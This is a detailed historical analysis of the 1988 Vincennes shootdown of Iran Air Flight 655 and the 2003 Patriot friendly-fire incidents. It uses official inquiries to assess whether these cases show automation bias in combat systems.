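# Mistaken shootdowns by Aegis and Patriot as precedents for automation bias in combat systems

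## How Aegis and Patriot identify aircraft, and what automation bias means

Aegis and Patriot are the main air-defence systems of the United States Navy and the United States Army. The Navy's warships carry Aegis, while the Army operates Patriot from batteries on land. Each system combines a powerful radar, computers that track every object the radar finds, and missiles that can destroy an aircraft or another missile. In three well-known cases, crews used these systems against the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18. Writers on military AI commonly cite these cases as examples of automation bias, which means over-reliance on an automated system's output, even when contrary evidence is available.

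However, the 2003 and 1988 errors were of opposite kinds. In 2003, the crews accepted incorrect classifications from Patriot. The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar emissions, and so threatens the battery itself) and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by the Army psychologist who studied both incidents. In 1988, the ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain that a fighter was descending toward them. When the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that sailors had misread the radar data.

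*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Aegis and Patriot in a single case study of how organisations build automation bias into their routines, but it describes the Vincennes shootdown as an instance of bias against the automation. Whether the term "automation bias" can cover both cases depends on which tasks the operators and the system each perform between radar detection and launch.

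### From radar return to launch

At 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988, the Vincennes's radar detected an aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet. Seconds later the computer gave it track number 4131. A track is the system's record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed, altitude and label. This stage is almost entirely automatic. Beforehand, the crew sets the radar's power and sensitivity and switches on rules, which Aegis operators call doctrines, that the computer then applies by itself. One of these, drop-track doctrine, removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter. No such filter is perfect, and interference can leave a ghost track on the screen, which corresponds to no real object.

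Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment then sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the computer on the Vincennes queried air and surface tracks from five nautical miles outwards once a minute. An operator could also send a query by hand from a separate panel, after setting a range gate, the band of distances from which the panel accepted replies. The gate did not follow the aircraft as it moved, so an operator who did not adjust it could receive a reply from one aircraft and attribute it to another.

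Aegis and Patriot differ most in classification, which is deciding what kind of object a track is. Patriot's computer classifies tracks itself and shows the result as a symbol on the operator's screen. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities* lists its criteria as speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The lack of an IFF reply is also a criterion, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the RAF inquiry.

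In 1988, Aegis did not classify aircraft by type. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and that the decision was still a matter of human judgment. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe's account is preferable because it comes from the inquiry itself. The system had a climbing track and an IFF reply of the kind airliners give. A person still had to work out from this data that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew had no machine classification to overrule.

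Identification means classifying an object as friend, unknown, assumed hostile or hostile. Either system can assign an identity by rule or leave it to an operator. The Vincennes had such a rule, called an identification doctrine, running that day, but it covered only tracks moving at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner never flew much faster than 380. The airliner's first identity came from a human instruction instead, because the regional task force had told its ships to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

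A track that looks hostile becomes a candidate for engagement, subject to the rules of engagement, which state when a force may fire. Patriot's computer can rank such tracks and present them to the operator. Aegis can notify the crew of threatening targets and raise an alert when an inbound track crosses a set distance. The Vincennes crew had set air alerts for 45 to 55 miles and for 15 to 30 miles, but the data tapes show that no track triggered one during the engagement. Captain Will Rogers got his recommendation to fire from one of his officers, by voice.

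Launching missiles from the Vincennes required a physical act, and only the captain and his tactical action officer could release weapons. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and they reached the airliner after another 21 seconds. The whole sequence had lasted seven minutes and eight seconds. A Patriot crew may have less time. The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide about the Tornado. The operating mode determines whether a Patriot launch requires a human act.

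### What an IFF reply proves, and what silence does not

IFF has several modes, which can work together or singly, and Modes 1 and 4 matter for the Tornado. Mode 1 is a two-digit code that the aircrew selects in the cockpit. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) explains that it is military but unencrypted. Mode 4 sends an encrypted reply to an encrypted query, so a correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The RAF inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the wrong classification and the engagement.

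Modes II and III matter in the Vincennes case. Mode II is military. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, with a four-digit code from air traffic control. The tower at Bandar Abbas gave the airliner code 6760, and the ship's automatic queries picked up only that code. But Mode III does not prove that an aircraft is civilian, because Iranian military aircraft had used Modes I, II and III and at times followed commercial air routes.

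A reply can also come from a different aircraft than the one the operator is checking. One operator on the Vincennes received a Mode II reply, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states as fact that the signal came from a plane on the ground and that the operator attributed it to the aircraft taking off. The officers who reviewed the case in 1988 said only that a military aircraft on the ground was a plausible source. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have let its signal reach the ship, they said, but nobody could verify this.

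A missing IFF reply is harder to interpret than a reply. A missile has no transponder, and an enemy aircraft has no valid code to send. An enemy may also choose not to reply. On 18 April 1988, Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships did not reply in any mode all day. But friendly aircraft can also fail to reply. The RAF inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning, so its crew did not know. Sometimes the problem is with the unit sending the query. The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded, although every Coalition aircraft was using Mode 1.

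So silence is evidence that an aircraft is hostile only to the extent that enemies are silent more often than friends, and an operator's screen does not show that ratio. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that acknowledges the equipment may be at fault and advises sending aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short, the manual requires the crew to assume the contact is an enemy. That rule is defensible for a ship under threat, but it means the crew will treat an ambiguous contact as hostile just when nobody has time to check it.

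Patriot's computer already uses a missing reply to classify a track as a missile, so a crew that then queries the track, gets no answer and takes this as confirmation counts the same fact twice.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems' settings closely match. In the table below, the top two rows show who assigns an aircraft's identity, and the bottom two show who decides to fire.

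| Setting | Aegis | Patriot | What remains for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Operator judges location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions | Same | Assigning the identity |
| Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines, singly or together | Automatic identification mode | Checking the identity |
| Semi-automatic engagement | "Auto SM" doctrine: system picks out threats and notifies the crew | System picks out and ranks threats | Giving the order to fire |
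| Automatic engagement | "Auto-Special" doctrine: system fires at threats within set limits | System fires at threats within set limits | Halting the engagement |

The comparison is in the present tense, but its sources are old. The Patriot column is based on a February 1987 Army manual. The Aegis column draws on the 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, both written after the Vincennes shootdown. None of these sources documents the software that either service runs today.

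The evidence for 1988 is better. U.S. Department of Defense investigators listed IFF queries, identification, alerts and drop-track as the doctrines active on the Vincennes, so the ship was using automatic identification functions that day, with the narrow speed limits already described. The evidence for Auto SM and Auto-Special comes only from the later documents, and the missiles did not launch automatically, since Rogers turned a key. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode, but with a hold on its fire.

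Both of Patriot's engagement modes are well documented for 2003. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless the operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, whereas the RAF inquiry into the Tornado shootdown reported that the crew launched the missile.

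Each launcher also has its own switch between standby and ready. A launcher on standby cannot fire in any mode. If the crew returns it to ready while the system is in automatic mode, it may fire at once, which is how the F/A-18 was shot down.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar was a target and the tolerance for error was very high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and clutter. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. Later upgrades gave Patriot a role against ballistic missiles, and those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to work through step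 by step.

This changed the crew's job to supervisory control, in which a human oversees an automated process and intervenes instead of doing the task by hand. Hawley complains that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could steer the process short of stopping it.

### Automation bias and the concepts near it

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases against contradictory evidence. In the 2007 review, Hawley describes it as "unwarranted" over-reliance and treats it as one kind of automation misuse. Both definitions require the reliance to be excessive, so establishing the bias takes more than a wrong output and a bad outcome. One has to show that contrary evidence was available to the crew and deserved more weight than they gave it.

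Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, and the standard air-defence example is firing at an aircraft because the screen shows a missile symbol. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. An air-defence officer on a ship with the Vincennes's alert settings would make this error if he ignored an inbound attacker because no alert sounded. The Vincennes's crew did not make it in 1988, when they were watching the track closely.

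Complacency is a lapse in attention that can begin long before an operator has any decision to make. A Patriot operator who stops querying tracks during a quiet night is complacent, even if the computer gets every track right and no harm follows. The literature does not separate complacency from automation bias very well. In Hawley's 2007 review, automation bias produces failures of monitoring. The 2017 essay nearly reverses this order, with success in the 1991 Gulf War leading to complacency, and complacency to unwarranted trust. It seems clearer to use "complacency" for the lapse in watching and "automation bias" for giving undue weight to the machine's output.

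Justified reliance can look just like automation bias. American Patriot units fought eleven engagements in 2003, nine of them successful ones against real ballistic missiles. An operator who let the system handle one of those nine did little checking, but had good reason to trust it given the target's speed. Reliance is harder to judge when the crew has not been told about a known fault. Operational tests had shown before the war that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley reports that operator training did not cover this. A crew may therefore rely on a system reasonably, given what its instructors have said, while the organisation behind it cannot justify that reliance in the same way.

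Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit an existing belief, whatever the source of that belief. On the Vincennes, an operator who was sure he was following an F-14 kept reporting that it was losing altitude, while his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts consulted by the investigators suggested scenario fulfillment as an explanation, which means rejecting or misperceiving data that conflict with an expected course of events. This is nearly the reverse of a commission error, because the correct data were on the machine. The two are not fully separate here, though, because the belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came partly from an IFF reading on a panel.

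Kahn and colleagues prefer to describe the Vincennes shootdown as bias against the automation, which is a different problem. A person with this bias distrusts a correct output and discounts it, so the term does not apply to someone who never looks at the read-out.

### The incidents of 1988 and 2003

The Tornado's loss is dated to both 22 and 23 March because the aircraft was destroyed at 23:48 GMT on 22 March, when it was already 23 March in Kuwait. The F-16 incident is part of the Patriot record, but in that case the pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The date given here for the F-16 incident comes from StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weak source.

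| Date | System | Victim | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Aegis (USS Vincennes) | Iran Air Flight 655, Airbus A300 | 290 |
| 22 March 2003 (23 March local time) | Patriot | RAF Tornado GR4A | 2 |
| 25 March 2003 | Patriot, as the target of a US F-16 | US Patriot battery | None reported |
| 2003, after the Tornado | Patriot | US Navy F/A-18 | 1 |

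## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off. Captain Rogers was watching the boats, so he relied mainly on his officers for information about the aircraft. The fullest record of that morning is the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the two differed on the aircraft's IFF code, speed and altitude.

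The record is incomplete. The tapes preserved the button presses of most console operators, but not those of Rogers, his tactical action officer or his adviser on air threats. Fogarty also asked Iran for the airliner's flight recorder through diplomatic channels but did not get it.

### The gun battle

At about 03:30 GMT the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted thirteen. At 04:12 a superior ordered the Vincennes north to investigate, and the cruiser's helicopter flew ahead to watch the boats. At 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported that one group had fired on them, after they saw flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Rogers took tactical command of the Montgomery, and the two ships headed for the boats at high speed.

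At 06:39 the captain of the Vincennes asked permission to open fire on the Iranian boats. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, asked him to check that the boats were not leaving. The crew replied that they were approaching. Less gave permission at 06:41, and the cruiser opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner took off.

At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the ship's two five-inch guns. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer put the rudder hard over at 30 knots. The ship heeled, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, the room from which the crew directed the fighting. In the same minute, an operator there announced a possible F-14. The Vincennes kept firing at the boats until 07:03, about eight minutes after its missiles hit the airliner.

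### From detection to launch

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed Fogarty's findings and counted seven minutes and five seconds from first detection to the decision to fire. Fogarty's timeline gives seven minutes and eight seconds from detection to impact. The two figures cannot both be right, because 38 seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the impact, but the order of events is not in doubt. The ranges and altitudes below come from the ship's recorded data.

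| Time (GMT) | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task force it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
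| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate USS Sides broadcasts a warning |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Crew members are reporting a descent |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The identification supervisor checked the commercial flight schedule when the aircraft first appeared. A message to the ships five days earlier had listed Flight 655 for 06:20 on Tuesdays and Sundays. The flight was on a Sunday, 3 July, but it was 27 minutes late. Several crew members also believed they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence room report F-14s. Fogarty thought the report had probably come from that room, although the operator there denied it. Crist noted the denial and traced the F-14 identification to the IFF reading.

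At 06:51 Rogers's adviser on air threats told the task force that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the ship would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. At about this time an officer who had noticed that the aircraft was climbing slowly jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. According to Admiral Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

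Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from it. He instead had his crew point a fire-control radar at it, which a fighter's warning receiver would detect as a threat. Airliners do not normally carry such a receiver, so he could infer very little from the lack of a reaction.

The Vincennes made five radio warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The first military warning addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", and later ones an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The international warnings addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft at a given course and speed. Fogarty concluded that this wording did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought that the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres, was probably not listening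 to the distress frequency.

Estimates of how long Rogers had to think differ slightly. Fogarty estimated three minutes and 40 seconds from the moment Rogers learned of a possible threat, Crist about four minutes, and Crowe less than five. Crist added that Rogers really had under a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Crist placed the aircraft at nine miles when Rogers decided, but the tapes show it was still between ten and twelve miles away when Rogers turned the key.

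The tapes also record repeated mistakes at the consoles in the last minute. The air-warfare coordinator, who was new to the post, kept pressing "engage" without choosing a weapon, and each time the system prompted him to select one. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before the coordinator completed the steps to authorise it. The coordinator found the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

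### How one IFF reply became an F-14

The identification supervisor was using the panel for manual IFF queries. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a civilian and military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the range gate stayed over the airfield, so any transponder there could reply to his queries.

When a Mode II reply with the F-14 code, 1100, appeared on the panel, the supervisor announced a possible F-14 to all stations over the internal circuit. Another crew member labeled the track "F-14" on the large display. Crist wrote that this entry gave the aircraft a "positive, authoritative identification". His phrase describes how the crew treated the label rather than the quality of the evidence for it.

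There is strong evidence that the Mode II reply did not come from the airliner. Airbus told the investigators it had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. The ship's automatic queries, which the computer always tied to a particular track, returned only the airliner's civilian code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track reports over the command circuit, said he queried the aircraft again after the F-14 announcement and got only a Mode III reply.

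The reply's actual source is less certain. Fogarty's team suggested a C-130, F-4 or F-14 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Its signal could have reached the ship because the atmosphere that morning was trapping radio waves in a layer about 485 feet deep. The ship's IFF antenna may also have contributed. A routine check later in July found that one of its sixteen phase shifters, which steer its beam, was putting out no power. An analyst thought the fault minor but said it could let in occasional replies from outside the main beam.

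Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the Mode II reply, and the tapes cannot prove that there was one. The manual panel's readings did not always reach the system's records, so the absence of a Mode II reply from those records is not evidence against the supervisor. The testimony of two other crew members is harder to explain. Both remembered seeing code 1100, one of them on a console that displayed the system's own data. The supervisor also misremembered the civilian (Mode III) code as 6675. Fogarty attributed the wrong Mode III codes to imperfect recall, which may also explain some of the Mode II testimony, since everyone in the room had heard the announcement.

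Crowe denied that the misidentification was critical. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could also have used a civilian code as a disguise. This is a reasonable account of Rogers's duty, but it leaves out how the misidentification affected his crew. Crist observed that the air-warfare team, especially the tactical information coordinator, was convinced from the moment of the announcement that the aircraft was an F-14. If that conviction helped produce the false report of a descent, the IFF error mattered even though Rogers could have fired without it.

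### The descent that never happened

The airliner climbed continuously until the missiles hit it. The ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both showed the climb, and the transponder gave an altitude of 12,900 feet just before impact. Crew members on the Sides also remembered the aircraft climbing. In recorded radio warnings, the Vincennes's own crew correctly reported the climb, giving the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 06:52.

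Fogarty concluded that the altitudes Rogers received were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, and was still reporting this when the ship fired its missiles. Crowe estimated that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first of these reports and the decision to fire. Three other crew members supported the coordinator, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached the conclusion independently.

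Some of the crew remembered a descent that began earlier. One operator said that it began between 25 and 20 miles and that he had mentioned it on a different circuit, and another remembered the altitude falling at 20 miles. Several remembered a figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team traced one such memory to the aircraft's fall after it was hit, when it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile struck. Other memories of a descent before the launch may have the same origin, so the testimony is a poor guide to what the crew saw at the time.

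#### Scenario fulfillment

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested scenario fulfillment as an explanation. The coordinator's behaviour gives it some support. He testified that he used every gap on the circuit to report on the aircraft because he feared that the surface battle was distracting the officers. By the end he was shouting. He also thought the air-warfare coordinator was weak, and according to Fogarty's report, this drew him into a leading role, in which others accepted his reports. Crist considered scenario fulfillment the most reasonable explanation, since the coordinator could not have been reading the altitude off his console.

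But the timing fits this theory poorly. The F-14 announcement came at 06:50, and the altitudes reaching Rogers stayed correct for more than three minutes afterward, so belief in the F-14 cannot have been enough on its own to cause the error. Perhaps the stress became too much only as the aircraft came close, but the theory does not predict when that should happen, and it could equally have explained a false report about speed or course. It explains why the coordinator was prone to error, but not how he came to misreport the altitude.

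#### Range read as altitude

Fogarty's team thought it "entirely possible" that the coordinator had called out only ranges and that listeners took them for altitudes. Or he might have confused the two numbers on his own screen. Such confusion is plausible because the numbers were similar. As the range fell from 15 to 10 miles, the altitude rose from 11 to 13 thousand feet, so "twelve, eleven, ten" over a busy circuit could have meant either.

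Two details from the testimony closely fit the idea that someone read miles as thousands of feet. In Crist's summary, the aircraft was reported to be losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that results from this misreading. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles when the missiles were launched. His range was correct, and his altitude was the same number in thousands of feet. The investigators did not make either connection when they explained the error.

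The main problem with this explanation is that the coordinator himself said he had reported a falling altitude. Mishearing by others cannot fully explain that, because he would have had to misread his own screen. The explanation also fails to account for the descent that some of the crew remembered at 20 miles and beyond, where the range in miles was a much larger number than the altitude in thousands of feet.

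#### The reassigned track number

In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) argued that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart. She used regression and correlation to compare the altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and she interviewed Rogers. Her results supported his explanation, which involved confused track numbers and a second aircraft. She considered stress less important than Fogarty had.

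The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that the airliner's track number changed and its old number was reused, although the report's executive summary gives the number as 4131 from the start. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the Sides reported it over the data link between the ships as 4131. At 06:48 the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, adopted 4131 and signalled the other ships to drop 4474. Three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 and called up that number would have seen the course, speed and altitude of the wrong aircraft.

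Fogarty's report says that no confusion of tracks occurred on the link, because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That does not answer the objection, which concerns the old number, 4474. The tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds during 06:52 and got an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's formal message that day gave its speed as 445. The airliner's recorded speed before the missiles hit never exceeded about 385 knots.

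The matching speed is the most striking evidence for the theory, but it has another possible explanation. The witnesses who reported 445 or 450 knots also reported an altitude of 7,800 feet, as did the formal message. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet only as it fell, so the speed reading may come from those same seconds.

The timing is a bigger problem. The number 4474 vanished from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so it was gone by about 06:53:45, when the false reports to Rogers began. The tactical information coordinator, who made those reports, also remembered the track's number changing to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he knew the new number. A confusion of tracks could still explain the descent that others remembered at 20 to 25 miles, if their memories are accurate, and the coordinator might have heard about it from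 them. Showing this would require a record of the second aircraft's altitude over those minutes and evidence that somebody passed a reading from it to the coordinator, but the investigation's timeline includes neither.

*The Vicennes incident*, an article written more than five years after the shootdown, makes a weaker claim than Dotterway. It presents the mix-up of track numbers as one possible explanation for the confusion over the flight path, and says that some questions about the case may never be fully answered.

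Of the three explanations, the confusion of range and altitude fits the crucial half-minute best, because it accounts for the actual numbers. It is also compatible with scenario fulfillment, since someone expecting an attack is less likely to question why a climbing aircraft would start to dive. But none of the three has been proved, and Crowe called the misread altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake".

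### Whether the false report changed the decision

Crist and then Crowe endorsed the investigation report before the Secretary of Defense approved it on 19 August 1988. Both accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending had contributed to the shootdown.

Crist thought that the last report to Rogers, of an aircraft "rapidly descending directly toward the ship", may have been pivotal. He criticized the air-threat adviser who passed it on. The reports must have sounded increasingly hysterical, yet the adviser did not check the console in front of him, which would have shown at a glance that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers in turn trusted the adviser, who had served on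 the ship for five years.

Crowe thought no one could be sure how the report of a descent had affected Rogers, but that it probably had not determined his decision to fire. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could attack whether or not it was climbing. This one had come from an airfield that the Iranian military used, was flying straight at the ship during a battle, and had not answered any warning. All of this would still have been true if Rogers had known the aircraft was climbing. Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many.

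Crist's view has some merit. Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, but he held his fire. The reported dive was one of the few new pieces of information he received between then and the launch. In his report, Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data.

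But the range had changed too. Iran's Maverick missiles could reach 13 miles, and Rogers said that the ship's defences became less effective inside ten. He might have fired regardless of what he had heard about altitude. The descent report and the approach to ten miles came within the same half-minute, so we cannot separate their effects using the record. It is plausible that Rogers would have held fire if he had known the aircraft was climbing, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

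The Sides is sometimes useful as a comparison because its captain saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane further west. Two of his crew remembered identifying the first aircraft as a regular airline flight, although the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. However, the airliner was not flying towards the Sides, and the captain gave its expected distance from his ship as one reason for his judgment. These witnesses also testified after they knew it was an airliner. The comparison shows that a crew could read the climb correctly from 18 miles away, but not that the Sides's captain would have held his fire in Rogers's place.

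### The ship's position in Iranian waters

Fogarty found, in a single sentence citing the ship's deck log, that the Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters during the battle with the boats. His opinions on the surface battle do not discuss the crossing. The finding gives no time for it, so it is unclear whether the ship had already crossed when its radio operators told the aircraft, at 06:49 and again at 06:51, that they were in international waters. The wreckage fell 6.5 miles east of Hengham, an Iranian island, well inside the 12-mile territorial limit that Iran claims.

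The rules of engagement prohibited American ships from entering those waters except to pursue attackers who still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships. A critic could reply that the Vincennes had closed on the boats at high speed after the shots at its helicopter, and that small craft pursued by a ship will eventually turn towards it. Readers of the unclassified report could not easily judge between these positions because the censors had deleted almost all of the section on the rules, including the rule about territorial waters.

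The crossing is relevant to who was to blame, but not to why the crew misread the aircraft. Fogarty wrote that Iran shared responsibility for the deaths because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe went further and called Iran's actions the proximate cause, arguing that the Iranians had started the surface fight. If the fight continued in Iranian waters because the Vincennes had pursued the boats there, it is harder to blame Iran alone for the airliner's presence near the battle.

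## The three Patriot incidents of 2003

Fogarty's team could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the ship's data tapes. Nobody could do this for the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, because none of its electronic data recorders were working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Robert Riggs was a television reporter embedded with the battalion, and much of his account comes from unnamed Army sources.

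The official record consists mainly of short summaries: six pages on the RAF inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, brief statements by US Central Command, which ran the war, and a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. The Board reviewed all three incidents and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

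### The Tornado

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its crew had completed their checks, including the IFF switches, and were flying at the published speeds and heights for the return. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

The battery that fired was there mainly to protect ground troops from missiles, and its crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It was working almost alone. The Ministry of Defence reported that the battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links.

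#### A descent that fitted the criteria

Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles because the criteria were based on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began descending towards the base. The operators' screen then showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

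The computer applied its criteria as written, and a descending Tornado with a silent transponder met them, so the shootdown did not require a malfunction. Broad criteria are defensible when nobody knows which missiles an enemy has, because they reduce the chance of missing one, but they also match more aircraft. The RAF inquiry argued that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Its argument is strong, because large numbers of friendly aircraft flew home past the batteries every day and had to descend to land.

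Riggs's sources remembered that the false symbol indicated a cruise missile. The RAF inquiry is more reliable on this point because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

#### Why no IFF reply came

Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before the engines started, and it worked. The RAF inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault, but this is weak evidence that the transponder was still working at take-off, because the inquiry did not cite any record of a good reply either.

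The inquiry rejected early news stories that blamed the aircrew for not switching the IFF on. It had evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times, and concluded that he had not turned the equipment off, deliberately or by accident. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off. Such a check might have exposed the fault hours before the Tornado returned.

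It is harder to say how much the Mode 1 codes mattered. The Ministry of Defence listed their absence as a contributory factor, and suggested that the battery's poor link to headquarters had made them difficult to obtain. But the codes could have saved the Tornado only if its IFF fault was confined to Mode 4. If the power failure that the inquiry suspected had disabled the whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The inquiry called for more research into how the system fails.

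#### The minute before firing

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the misidentified Tornado as its flight path changed.

However, if the track had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting to see whether it changed course could have let it destroy the radar and kill the crew. The crew's training and the self-defence rule both favoured firing early, and the IFF query, their one quick check, had not shown whether the track was an aircraft or a missile.

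The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. This makes the missing communications equipment one of the more important factors, because it could have given the crew evidence that did not depend on the Tornado's transponder.

The aircrew had no warning either. Planners had written the return procedures without accounting for where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach. Had they done so, the inquiry said, the Tornado might have taken a different route. Crews had a procedure for IFF failure, but they could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

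McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, reanalysed the shootdown using a method that looks for missing controls across the whole system rather than stopping at the part that broke. The method suits this case because the IFF was the only equipment known to have failed, and both crews followed their instructions. The Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement and the aircrew flew the published profile, but together these instructions led an aircraft that was not answering IFF to descend towards a battery that would treat it as a missile.

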